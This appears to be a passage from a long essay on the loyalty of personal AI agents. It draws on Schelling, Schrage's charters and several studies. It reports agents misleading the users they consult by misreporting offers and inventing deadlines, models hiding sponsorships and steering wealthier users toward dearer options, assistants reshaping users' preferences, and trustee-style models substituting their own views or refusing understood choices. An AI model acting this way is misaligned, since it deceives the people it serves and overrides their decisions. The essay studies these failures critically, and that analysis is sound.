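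Helping someone in this state means taking sides. Usually that is easy, as when a friend keeps a drunk person's car keys. Schelling gives a harder case from an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which Captain Ahab begs his sailors not to burn the stump of his leg to seal the wound. They hold him down and burn it, and afterwards he bears no grudge. Schelling first thought the sailors were plainly right, since in Ahab's place he would thank them. Then he noticed that his thanks would come from someone no longer in pain. He concluded that he could not weigh an hour of agony against a life, and that he was only siding with the Ahab who wanted to live.

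The same doubt applies to a user's standing instructions, which people mostly write when they are calm. Schelling remarks, "I write only when I am awake," so his writing leaves out the self that would rather stay in bed. The self that makes the plans is also not always the wiser one. He mentions girls with anorexia, whose control over food is itself the danger, and attempts to quit smoking that are so hopeless that giving up would be better.

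Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, writes that American law mostly does not enforce promises people make to themselves. For example, a guest at a weight-loss resort cannot legally bind the management to keep them there. But the law sometimes imposes a delay, which stops people from acting on impulses that fade before it ends. Schelling recommends that people set similar rules for themselves, "requiring notice before relapse".

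A personal agent could easily apply such a rule. For example, the user might ban takeaways after ten at night and require a day's notice to lift the ban. They could still change their mind, but a craving would have to last until the next evening before the agent acted on it. The delay works well for choices like this, but badly when a request cannot wait.

### The override at 11 pm

*Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, an August 2026 working paper by Schrage of the MIT Sloan School of Management, applies Schelling's idea to AI agents. Schrage argues that whenever a user delegates something consequential, the agent becomes the ally of one of the user's selves, by default whichever one is typing. The usual principal-agent problem is that an agent may be disloyal, but Schrage worries that even a perfectly loyal agent may serve "the wrong principal", because one person contains several.

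His remedy is a charter, a set of standing instructions on what the agent should do, what it should question and when it should ask permission. His sample charter for a chief financial officer (CFO) forbids the agent to assume that her latest instruction overrides commitments she made deliberately. If the two conflict, the agent must show her the earlier commitment, the proposed action and the financial consequences. She can still reverse the commitment, and the agent's job is to make clear whether she has reconsidered it or merely drifted from it.

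For important conflicts, Schrage adds "Reflective Escrow", in which the agent finishes the work but holds back the result until the user revises the instruction. The revision has to change an assumption, a criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off, not just the wording.

In Schrage's example, a CFO has told her agent to flag any supplier's renewal that raises the price by more than 5%. At 11 pm she tells it to push one through anyway. According to Schrage, the agent logs the conflict instead of complying or refusing. This is sensible if the renewal can wait until morning. But suppose the contract is worth $200,000, the increase is 8%, and at midnight it becomes 15%. Waiting would cost the company $14,000. Logging the conflict then doesn't let the agent avoid the choice, because unless it also renews before midnight, it has in effect refused.

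Escrow lets the CFO settle the matter that night. She could write that the only other bidder withdrew this afternoon, which is a changed assumption, and the agent might confirm it from her inbox. Or she could write that 8% is a fair price for not reopening the negotiations. This is a changed trade-off and may be sincere, but an exhausted person would also write it just to get to bed. The agent would have to release the renewal in both cases. Schrage says that a revision isn't a commitment if it takes no effort to fake, yet a CFO with a language model can produce a plausible one in seconds.

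Asking for a reason may work better than asking for approval. In Yan's experiment, people who had written their own rules approved most of the unrequested actions once the simulated agent asked about them. Under Schrage's charter, the agent must not merely ask the CFO to "confirm". But his paper is a proposal, and no trial has compared escrow with an ordinary confirmation.

Schrage also has to explain why the charter should override what the user wants in the moment. He denies that any self is the true one. He argues that the charter has authority because the user wrote it after reflection, away from immediate temptation, and willing to be judged by the results. This is a reasonable presumption for a CFO's spending rules, but it also favours the self that likes writing rules, which is the bias Schelling noticed in himself.

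Schrage himself doubts that people who did not enjoy tracking their steps and sleep would want software that tracks several selves. He also warns that constant deliberation could crowd out the unselfconscious activity that makes up much of a good life. He would reserve the method for decisions with large or lasting consequences.

He also predicts that people who let agents bypass their deliberation will report more satisfaction and productivity, and he accepts that both gains will be real. So he needs other evidence of harm. His charter could provide it, because the agent records what happens each time the user departs from a commitment. If late-night overrides turned out as well as following the original rules, the case for resisting them would be weak.

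### When the user's ideals change

The user who gave up meat and later wants it again may have changed their mind about animals or their health, rather than lapsed. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) considers how a personalised AI advisor should respond to such changes. The advisor he imagines keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they would like to be, and gives advice intended to help the user become more like that person.

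Suppose a vegetarian user is staying with a generous host who serves meat. The advisor mentions the user's ideal, and the user replies that it isn't theirs. Lang sees three explanations. The advisor may have misunderstood the user from the start, the user's values may have changed, or the user may still hold the ideal and be disowning it because the food smells good. The user can never outgrow the original ideal if the advisor holds to it, which Lang calls dropping anchor, but an advisor that accepts every revision, which he calls chasing the horizon, will endorse any excuse.

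Lang gives some default support to the values a person endorses on reflection. He doesn't make them decisive, because an impulse that conflicts with them is occasionally better than they are. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. An advisor loyal to Huck's considered principles would have told him to turn Jim in.

Lang proposes that the advisor and the user reason together. The advisor asks what the user used to believe, how they felt when they heard the advice, and why this sacrifice seems too much when earlier ones did not. A sudden, large and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one with an obvious cause. The user doesn't have to prove that eating meat is right, only that their view has really changed. If the conversation doesn't settle the question, the advisor leaves its models as they are and waits for more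 evidence.

That is easier for an advisor, who can wait, than for an agent that does the shopping. The agent has to buy something, and if it leaves its model of the user unchanged, it buys the tofu. Lang's method also favours people who explain themselves well. Ellis and Huang found that many people describe even simple preferences poorly, so someone could have changed completely and still fail to persuade their agent. For a weekly shop, it seems better to buy what the user now asks for and mention the old ideal once. Requiring stronger evidence that the user has changed makes more sense for a decision the user could not reverse.

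Some decisions change the values a person would use to judge them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change a person's values in this way personally transformative, and having a child is a common example. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for changing selves*, describes spending a long time deciding whether to adopt. His values at the time might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adoption.

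In his book on the subject, Pettigrew proposes that people use their current beliefs about what will happen, but judge the outcomes by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Leaving out the past, the value of an option $a$ is

$$V(a)=w\,u_{\text{now}}(a)+(1-w)\,u_{\text{later}}(a)$$

where $w$ is the weight on present values. Suppose someone now gives a childless life 7 out of 10 and parenthood 4. If they adopt, they will come to give parenthood 9. If they don't, they will go on giving their childless life 7. With equal weights, adopting scores 6.5 and staying childless scores 7. Adopting comes out ahead only if $w$ is below 0.4.

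The formula shows what the decision depends on, but somebody still has to choose $w$. It also assumes that a 9 from the future parent means as much as a 9 from the present self. Schelling denies that there is any agreed way to make such comparisons within one person, just as many economists deny it between two people. An agent would also have to predict the later score. It has no record of this user as a parent, so it would probably rely on what parents in general say, and many of them are describing values they acquired by becoming parents.

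### When the agent causes the change

A personal agent may also change its user's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. So far this is Schelling's problem. But the assistant may have learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and it may have been soothing them for months. Alice ends up content with a result that would have horrified her when she set the assistant up.

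To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the person's reward function depend on their state of mind, $\theta$, which the AI's actions can alter. The same meal can then score differently depending on which $\theta$ does the judging, and a designer has to choose one. Three of the possible choices are

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t),\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t),\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$$

These score every step by the person's initial preferences, by the preferences they have at each step, and by their final preferences.

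Consider an agent that handles a user's meals for two months. Each month it can order ingredients or ready-made meals. The user likes cooking, and gives a month of it 6 and a month of ready-made meals 4. But one month without cooking is enough to put them off it. After that they give cooking 1 and ready-made meals 9. The totals for two months are:

| What the agent orders | By the earlier preferences | By the later preferences | By each month's own preferences |
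|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients both months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ready-made meals both months | 8 | 18 | 13 |

Mixing the two scores lower than the best plan in every column. Ingredients score highest under the earlier preferences, and ready-made meals score highest under the later ones. Ready-made meals also score highest in the last column, although the user starts out preferring to cook, because the second month's 9 more than makes up for the first month's 4. If the agent's developer rewards it for satisfied users over two months, it will do best by ending the user's interest in cooking, even if it doesn't intend this.

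Asking the user afterwards won't settle which plan was right, because users who kept cooking are glad they did and users who stopped are even more glad they stopped. Pettigrew reports that Paul and Cass Sunstein raise a similar worry about "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice. If the nudge itself changed a person's values, their later approval is weak evidence that it was legitimate.

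We can't settle the question from the numbers either. Suppose the user starts out liking ready-made meals, and a month of the agent's recipes turns them into a keen cook. The table could have the same numbers with the labels swapped, yet many people would now call the agent's influence a success. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where the influence can look desirable if the same numbers come with a different story.

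Sticking to a user's initial preferences isn't safe either, because it can lock people into views they would otherwise have outgrown, or make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he doesn't expect it to make him happy. If his assistant encourages him until he becomes a poet, he will hate being one, but an assistant faithful to his original ambition would encourage him anyway.

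Limiting how far ahead the agent plans removes some of its incentive to influence the user. If it considered only the coming month, the meals agent would order ingredients, because 6 is more than 4. But some harmful influence brings an immediate reward, such as clickbait, which gets attention today and loses trust later. A longer horizon helps in that case.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find that each either permits influence people would object to or makes the AI far too cautious. Their most cautious proposal lets the AI act only if the result is at least as good as if it had done nothing, according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. If the user would otherwise have bought groceries and cooked, the meals agent could order the same groceries and little else. It couldn't order ready-made meals, because they score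 8 by the user's earlier preferences, while cooking scores 12.

Before the first month, the agent could tell the user that a month of ready-made meals may put them off cooking, and ask whether they would mind. Carroll and colleagues note that their framework can express such wishes about one's own preferences only indirectly. Asking first is far from perfect, since people are poor at imagining themselves with different tastes, but it lets the user answer before the agent has influenced them. The paper's examples are also deliberately simple and don't measure how much real assistants change people, and the user in the meals example might keep cooking every Sunday anyway.

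### Delegates and trustees

So far, the choice has been between what the user wants at different times. An agent might instead consider what is good for the user. Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' expressed wishes a delegate, and one who uses their own judgement about voters' interests a trustee.

Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2026), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models play both roles. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. As a delegate, a model predicted how each of them would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person in the short term and in the long term, and the researchers combined the estimates:

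$$U=\alpha\,u_{\text{short}}+(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

The vote went to the option with the higher $U$. A low $\alpha$ gives more weight to the long term. A second version split the next 30 years into six periods and discounted the later ones. Some of the policies, such as raising the minimum wage, were contested, but experts largely agree on five others, including vaccination and water fluoridation. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning any voter.

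On policies that experts agree on, trustees that emphasised the long term mostly moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% of the imaginary voters to nearly all of them. On contested policies, the trustees moved towards the models' own opinions. Fulay and colleagues found that GPT-4o's votes matched its own view 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee, compared with 57% and 72% for Claude Sonnet. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average.

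The shift varied greatly by party and income. On contested policies, votes cast on behalf of Republicans agreed with the model's view 19% of the time under delegates and nearly 62% under trustees. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off: trustees follow the experts more closely but are more biased. Both results may have a single cause, which is that the model replaces the voter's opinion with its own. On every policy with expert agreement, each model's own view matched the experts', so a model that did this would look wise on those policies and biased on the others. To distinguish wisdom from this substitution, the researchers would have needed questions on which the model is wrong and the experts are right.

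The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether a vote served their interests, or even whether the delegates had predicted it correctly. Many people vote for what they think is fair, and adding up the benefits to the voter leaves that out. The models are also old. Still, personal agents face the same risk, because a model asked to judge what is best for a user in the long run may answer with what it thinks is best in general.

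There is a good case for some paternalism. An agent that tells people what they want to hear, as chatbots are known to do, can harm them by keeping them from the truth. Many users would be angry if an agent noticed that a supplement interacts badly with their medicine and ordered it without warning them. People also sometimes ask others to overrule them, as Alice did.

For the supplement, however, a warning is more appropriate than a refusal. If the agent still refuses to order it once the user knows about the interaction, it is overriding a choice the user understands. The agent may be right, but the user has only its judgement to go on, and that judgement could be its developer's default opinion. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread trustee-like behaviour would concentrate power in the companies that provide the models. A popular model could push millions of people the same way.

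Alice's request is the better model, since she gave her agent authority over one part of her life and could take it back. Requiring a day's notice to take it back would protect her from a passing craving without binding her permanently. This assumes the agent can tell the user what it is doing and the user can answer.

### When the user can no longer answer

In advance care planning, people record which treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide. Sim, Quek and colleagues explored whether an AI agent could speak for them in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026). They ran four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68, most of whom had experienced serious illness themselves or in their family.

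Each participant told an agent built on GPT-4o what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then decided whether they would want doctors to attempt CPR if their heart stopped in each of five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after making each decision. Their feedback went into the prompt for the next scenario.

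Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%) after reading its reasons. Their record of individual choices shows that the agent's recommendation matched the participant's own prior decision in only 56 cases (about 75%). In 9 of the other 19, the participant switched to the agent's answer.

The participants who came to agree with the agent may have learned something from it. One said it gave her words for what she was feeling. Or its fluent explanations may have persuaded them to abandon a sound decision. Another participant found the agent too agreeable and wanted it to challenge him. An unconscious patient cannot reconsider after hearing the agent's explanation, so the 56 is the better guide to how the agent would perform in a hospital. In 13 of the 19 mismatches, the agent recommended resuscitation for someone who had declined it, and in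 the other 6 it recommended against resuscitation for someone who wanted it.

Even the 56 matches largely reflect what people in general want. Giving everyone the group's most common answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 decisions, though that rule depends on already knowing people's answers. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies also misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. One participant's mother had wanted a quiet death, but he panicked in her last hours and told the doctor the wrong thing.

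The earlier remedies mostly fail here because the patient can't give a revised instruction to release a decision from escrow, or explain to the agent how their values have changed. One participant liked the idea of a "buddy" agent that would change with her as she aged, but she also worried about continual learning and valued the stability of a fixed legal document. Both wishes make sense at different times. The agent should learn from her while she can still correct it. Once she can't, any change would come from the model or from other people, so the agent should keep to the last version she confirmed.

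That version could be years out of date. Another participant said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the agent. Regular reviews would help, though healthy people have trouble imagining serious illness. One participant asked the agent to describe how much she would suffer in each scenario, because otherwise she would assume she'd return to normal life and say yes to CPR. Sim and colleagues doubt that anyone could make such forecasts reliably.

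Several participants wanted a relative or doctor to approve whatever the agent recommended. A daughter might know that her father had changed his mind since he last used the agent, or notice that his situation was nothing like the one he had imagined. But 6 of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to act for them, and those 6 would most need an agent to do it.

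## When an agent knows its user and still acts against them

A car dealer who has served the same family for twenty years may know what they like and how much they would pay for it. He can use that knowledge to find them the right car or to charge them more. Similarly, interviews, a long memory and access to an inbox can help a personal agent know its user, but they don't make it loyal, in the sense of using what it knows for the user's benefit.

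An agent that knows its user well can still fail them, for reasons that need different remedies. Training can give a model unintended habits, such as favouring products at the top of a page. The company behind the agent may earn more when the agent steers its user towards certain purchases. Even a perfectly loyal agent can get a bad deal because the other side has a better agent. A user who has paid a little too much for a hotel will find it hard to tell whether any of these things happened, and if so, which.

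### Dearer flights for richer users

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents treat people differently according to how rich they seem. They invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute had two versions, such as having a high net worth or living paycheck to paycheck, and the users covered every combination. Each of the 16 wealthy users therefore had a poor counterpart who was the same on the other four attributes.

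Agents built on 13 models searched for flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans and doctoral programmes in computer science. Each catalogue had 200 options at fixed prices, so an agent could change only what it recommended. In the main test, an agent could look up facts about its user, but nobody told it to take wealth into account. It recommended five options, and the researchers compared their average price for wealthy and poor users. They ran about 325,000 trials across all their tests.

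Eight of the 13 models recommended dearer options to wealthier users making identical requests, in every category with enough valid results. These are the gaps between wealthy and poor users for six of the models tested:

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
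| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Larger models were not safer. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect overall. For flights, the gap grew with model size from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, though it was a little smaller for the newer GPT-5.5.

Each figure averages over four kinds of request. The user asked for any flight, the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight, or a flight under $200. Requests about insurance and doctoral programmes took similar forms.

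When the user simply asks for a flight, a gap may not be disloyal. Money usually matters less to people who have more of it, so a wealthy traveller is more likely to pay $100 to avoid a connection. An agent that ignored this would be worse at judging what its user wants. But an agent that relied on it could be wrong about a particular user, since some people are wealthy partly because they are frugal. The experiment can't settle whether the gap is disloyal, because its users are invented and have no preferences beyond their profiles.

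Priyanshu and colleagues see a sign of upselling in their results because personal information raised the prices of agents' recommendations for wealthy users more than it lowered them for poor users. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor ones. For insurance, the figures were $172 more and $14 less. But a loyal agent could produce the same pattern if it recommends fairly cheap options when it knows nothing about the user, since learning that a user is poor would give it little reason to recommend something cheaper.

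The results are much harder to defend when the user asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations then averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones, even though the catalogue included a $91 flight. In one trial, an agent read three emails about its user's finances and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the user had asked for the most affordable fare. The agents rarely said they had weighed price against anything else.

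"Cheapest" is sometimes shorthand. With the flight to Chicago, the family dinner gave the agent a specific reason to depart from the literal instruction. A healthy bank balance is not such a reason, because it is at best weak evidence of what the user might want, and the user's request for the cheapest option is much stronger evidence. The researchers suggest that the models interpret "cheapest" as the cheapest option that someone this rich would find acceptable.

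Some of these gaps aren't clear failures. When users asked for the cheapest flight, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had gaps of only about $20. Because the measure averages five recommendations, an agent could list the cheapest flight first and still show a small gap by suggesting slightly better alternatives to wealthy users. This can't account for Gemini 2.5 Flash's average of $336, because if one of its five flights cost $91, the other four would have to average about $397.

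A price limit nearly closed the gap for most of the more capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this effect comes from the limit itself, since a $200 limit and a $91 minimum allow a gap of at most $109. The result also fits Shimizu and colleagues' finding that models respect a limit when the user gives it as a number, so a user who wants a cheap flight should probably state a maximum price.

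### What happens when users hide data

Nobody in this experiment had anything to sell, and the instructions to the agents were neutral. The steering therefore probably came from training, perhaps because models learn from text in which rich people mostly buy expensive things. Models from different companies also steered largely the same users toward the more expensive options.

An obvious remedy is to hide the user's wealth from the agent. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked access to the user's finances, the flight gap fell to between −$11 and $17 for all 13 models. Blocking any other part of the profile left most of the gap and sometimes widened it. For example, hiding the user's job raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model then relied more on the financial information.

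When an agent was blocked from seeing its user's finances, it could still look up whether the user was an executive in an expensive neighbourhood or an hourly worker in a poor one, but this made almost no difference to the flights it recommended. That result is more encouraging than the researchers' conclusion, which is that hiding data is not enough because agents can work out wealth from whatever remains.

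Hiding finances is much harder in a real inbox, where financial details may appear in thousands of messages. In another part of the experiment, the agents had no profile and could only read the user's emails. Each user had ten emails, two for each part of the profile, and one of the financial emails mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or an income of $31,400. Claude Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $59 when it could open all ten emails and $248 when it could open only two.

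Limiting how many emails the agents could open made things worse because the agents chose which ones to read. With a limit of two, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials, so it saw the user's finances and little else. A cautious user who lets an agent read only a few messages could get worse treatment than one who lets it read everything. When the agents could see only subject lines, which were the same for rich and poor users, no model showed a statistically significant gap.

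Blocking all access to finances also has a drawback, since a loyal agent might need the information that its user is two months behind on rent. It would be better if the agent could have this information without misusing it. GPT-5-nano looked up its user's finances in 87% of trials and still had a flight gap of only $13. The small gap may reflect restraint that a developer could train into other models, or GPT-5-nano may be too weak to make much use of what it finds.

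### Habits that have nothing to do with the user

An agent can also act against its user for reasons unrelated to what it knows about them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They told agents to pick something that would suit a typical person, and shuffled the products between trials so that position was unrelated to quality.

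A product's position still mattered a great deal. All three main models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand one. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a typical product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. With both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double the price without losing sales. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect.

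The models also chose some products much more often than others. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models, and some brands of stapler never sold. In a separate test where the listings differed only in price, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest about 9% of the time when the difference was small. Each such mistake makes the user pay slightly more for the same product.

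In a real shop, products near the top often sell well for good reasons, and human shoppers favour them too. A preference for the top row can therefore make sense, but it also lets the shop's owner influence the agent. The models were slightly less likely to choose a product labelled "sponsored", but an advertiser who got a top-row position in exchange for the label would still gain much more than they lost. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance of choosing a typical product from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

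Sellers can exploit these habits without the shop's help. Allouah and colleagues told another AI system to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agents without inventing features. On average, a single rewrite raised the product's share of sales by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 22 points. The agent's user would see only a sensible explanation for choosing that mousepad.

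These models are now old, and their preferences have probably changed. Such changes can be sudden. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference flipped from the bottom row to the top. A user who had learned to correct for the old preference would then have been correcting in the wrong direction.

### When the other side has a better agent

Some users get worse deals from an agent that is doing its best for them. Anthropic also tested the effect of giving some people a weaker model in the trial where Claude interviewed volunteers and then traded their belongings. The volunteers were 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend. Their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total and never checked with them before agreeing.

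The company ran four versions of this market at the same time, and the volunteers exchanged goods according to the results of one. In two versions, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The volunteers didn't know about this difference.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median item cost $12, so these differences were substantial. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

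The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Each participant also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

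With only 28 participants, the test could have missed a modest ability to tell the difference. Participants may also have cared more about what they bought than about a few dollars, in which case preferring the Haiku result was no mistake. The fairness ratings are more worrying, because $38 sounds fair for a broken bike and the seller has no way to know that another agent would have got $65.

Instructions made less difference than the model did. Volunteers who told their agents to bargain hard were not significantly more likely to sell, and got no better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Imas and colleagues, however, found that the prompt mattered much more than the model in their car negotiations. The results may differ because Claude interviewed Anthropic's volunteers and turned their wishes into competent instructions, so that their skill at writing prompts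 mattered less.

Krier expects good agents to become so cheap that inequality between them fades, and suggests that governments could meanwhile pay for basic ones, much as they pay for public defenders. This would help people who would otherwise have no agent. But when everyone in a market has an agent, how well a user does depends on how their agent compares with the others. Haiku was a basic agent, and its users paid more and sold for less.

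### When the provider profits

The provider's own interests, such as Meta's hope of earning fees when Muse buys something, could also make an agent disloyal. The provider usually controls the agent's hidden instructions and often its training. The user sees what the agent buys but not the alternatives it passed over, so the provider can steer users with little risk of being caught.

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), uses Amazon as an example. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent can buy goods from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. This gives shoppers more choice, but Amazon gains from keeping them in the app and from learning what they buy elsewhere. According to the brief, users don't know how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. The example shows that Amazon has a conflict of interest,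 but not that its agent gives bad advice.

There is better evidence that models would go along with a provider that wanted to steer users. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the provider's instructions prompted 23 language models to favour sponsored products. Most recommended these products over cheaper equivalents and concealed that they were sponsored. They mostly did this by leaving things out and describing options selectively, rather than by lying outright. The experiment doesn't show how many companies give such instructions.

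Requiring companies to disclose these interests would be the lightest remedy. Genasci Smith and colleagues support disclosure but doubt it is enough, because people need time, attention and skill to use the information, and an alternative if they dislike what they learn. An agent that accepts terms and conditions for its user may even agree to the disclosure without the user reading it.

They propose a legal duty of loyalty instead, starting in areas such as health and finance. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents, since software has no money to pay damages. These companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that seriously harm the users' interests. They would need users' consent to use their data for anything beyond their instructions, and before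 the agent took certain high-stakes actions. A draft bill by the US senator Mark Warner would similarly ban registered agents from benefiting at their users' expense.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, would rather change who controls the agent. They want people to have "agent advocates" that run on their own devices or in an encrypted private cloud, independent of any platform. They think this requires governments to support capable open models, affordable computing power and shared technical standards, and to stop platforms from blocking these agents. They admit that companies making agent advocates would face the same temptations as everyone else, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty.

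Neither proposal would necessarily remove habits that a model learns in training. A ban on favouring business partners would not have affected the $208 gap, because the experiment had no business partners. Running an open model on a home computer would prevent a company from steering it for profit, but the model could still recommend more expensive flights to wealthy users. Anyone can download the Qwen models that Priyanshu and colleagues tested, and the two larger ones recommended flights that cost wealthy users about $140 more.

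### Whether competition would weed out disloyal agents

Krier expects competition to deal with most of this. He writes that when users can switch agents with almost no difficulty, "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned". For this to work, users must be able to recognise a disloyal agent, leave it easily, and find a better one.

Recognising when an agent acts against its user is difficult, even for a user who helped to build it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK on agents that would represent them in decisions about home energy. Each person filled in a survey, which GPT-5 used to write a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, tried the agent on three scenarios and had it revised if its answers were too far from their own. Ten of the 12 later agreed strongly that their agent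 represented their preferences well.

The agents did much worse on new scenarios. Some agreed with their person almost every time, while others almost never did. The people sometimes answered "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed an idea, but the agents never did. One scenario proposed slowing down the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the person opposed the idea and the agent supported it. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, whereas the agents emphasised the benefits to the grid.

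Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had watched their agents improve until the answers looked right, and had seen their own remarks appear in the agents' reasoning. People also tend to like things they helped make, and to accept flattering general descriptions as personal. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. Each person saw only one agent, so none of them could see that the agents were much more alike than the people they represented.

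The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that taking part caused the excessive trust. Few people have settled views on household energy, so some of the disagreement may reflect opinions that would have changed by the following week anyway. Participants also gave their ratings without having seen their agents' answers to the new scenarios, but a user choosing between agents would similarly have to judge future decisions from a few good ones.

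An agent that gets good results for its user may still mislead them. For *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations in which some agents could consult a user, played by another AI system. Agents with a user to consult won 13.7% more on average. In 14.3% of games, however, they misled or improperly pressured that user, for example by misreporting the other side's offer or inventing a deadline. This behaviour was unrelated to how much the agent won, so a user couldn't reliably have detected it from the deals alone.

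Small overpayments are also hard to see among ordinary differences in price. Suppose an agent steers its user towards hotels that cost an average of $10 too much, while prices for similar rooms vary by about $60 from one booking to the next. After $n$ bookings, chance alone could shift the user's average by roughly $60/\sqrt{n}$ dollars. For the $10 to be twice that size, the user needs

$$n=\left(\frac{2\times 60}{10}\right)^2=144$$

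Someone who books ten hotels a year would need more than 14 years to notice an agent's disloyalty, even if they kept careful records and knew the usual price of every room. If users can't detect it, competition will reward agents that seem loyal, as most of the energy agents did.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that switching agents will be easy. An agent that has worked for someone for years knows things about that person that a new one would have to learn, and platforms can design their services to work best with their own agents. This lock-in may be weaker than they fear for routine purchases, since a new agent with access to the same inbox could learn a lot on its first day. It would be stronger for anything the user had explained only in conversation, unless the user had a legal right to transfer records of those conversations.

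A user who does leave may not find a much better agent. Competition removes a fault only if some rival lacks it, and models from four different families steered wealthy users towards more expensive options. But the models differed enough that someone who wanted the cheapest flight would have been much better off with GPT-5 than with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though they may not have known that.

Krier's argument is much stronger if someone other than the user checks the agent. Few people test a car's brakes before buying it, but unsafe cars lose customers once a laboratory publishes its results. An organisation could send an agent the same request thousands of times, as a rich user and as a poor one, and find in a day differences in treatment that a single user would miss for years. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that show how each shopping agent responds to prices, positions and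 badges. Krier accepts that some cases may need more than market forces, and mentions oversight and intermediaries.

Testers would have to repeat their tests after every update, as Gemini's sudden preference for the top row shows. Tests with invented users would also reveal little about an agent that has spent three years learning about one real person. To test that agent, they could copy its memory, change only the user's finances in the copy, and compare what the agent recommends with each version. The user would have to trust the testers with everything the agent knows.

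## The criticism that personal agents treat people as optimising consumers

An agent could pass every test of loyalty and still be loyal to a simplified version of its user. Critics say that current designs produce exactly this, because they treat the user as an optimising consumer: someone with fixed tastes who picks the best option they can afford. Step by step, the argument is:

1. To act without asking, an agent needs a ranking of the possible outcomes.
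2. It gets this ranking from what the user buys, clicks on and pays.
3. It then takes the action that scores highest.
4. A ranking of this kind leaves out some of what people value.
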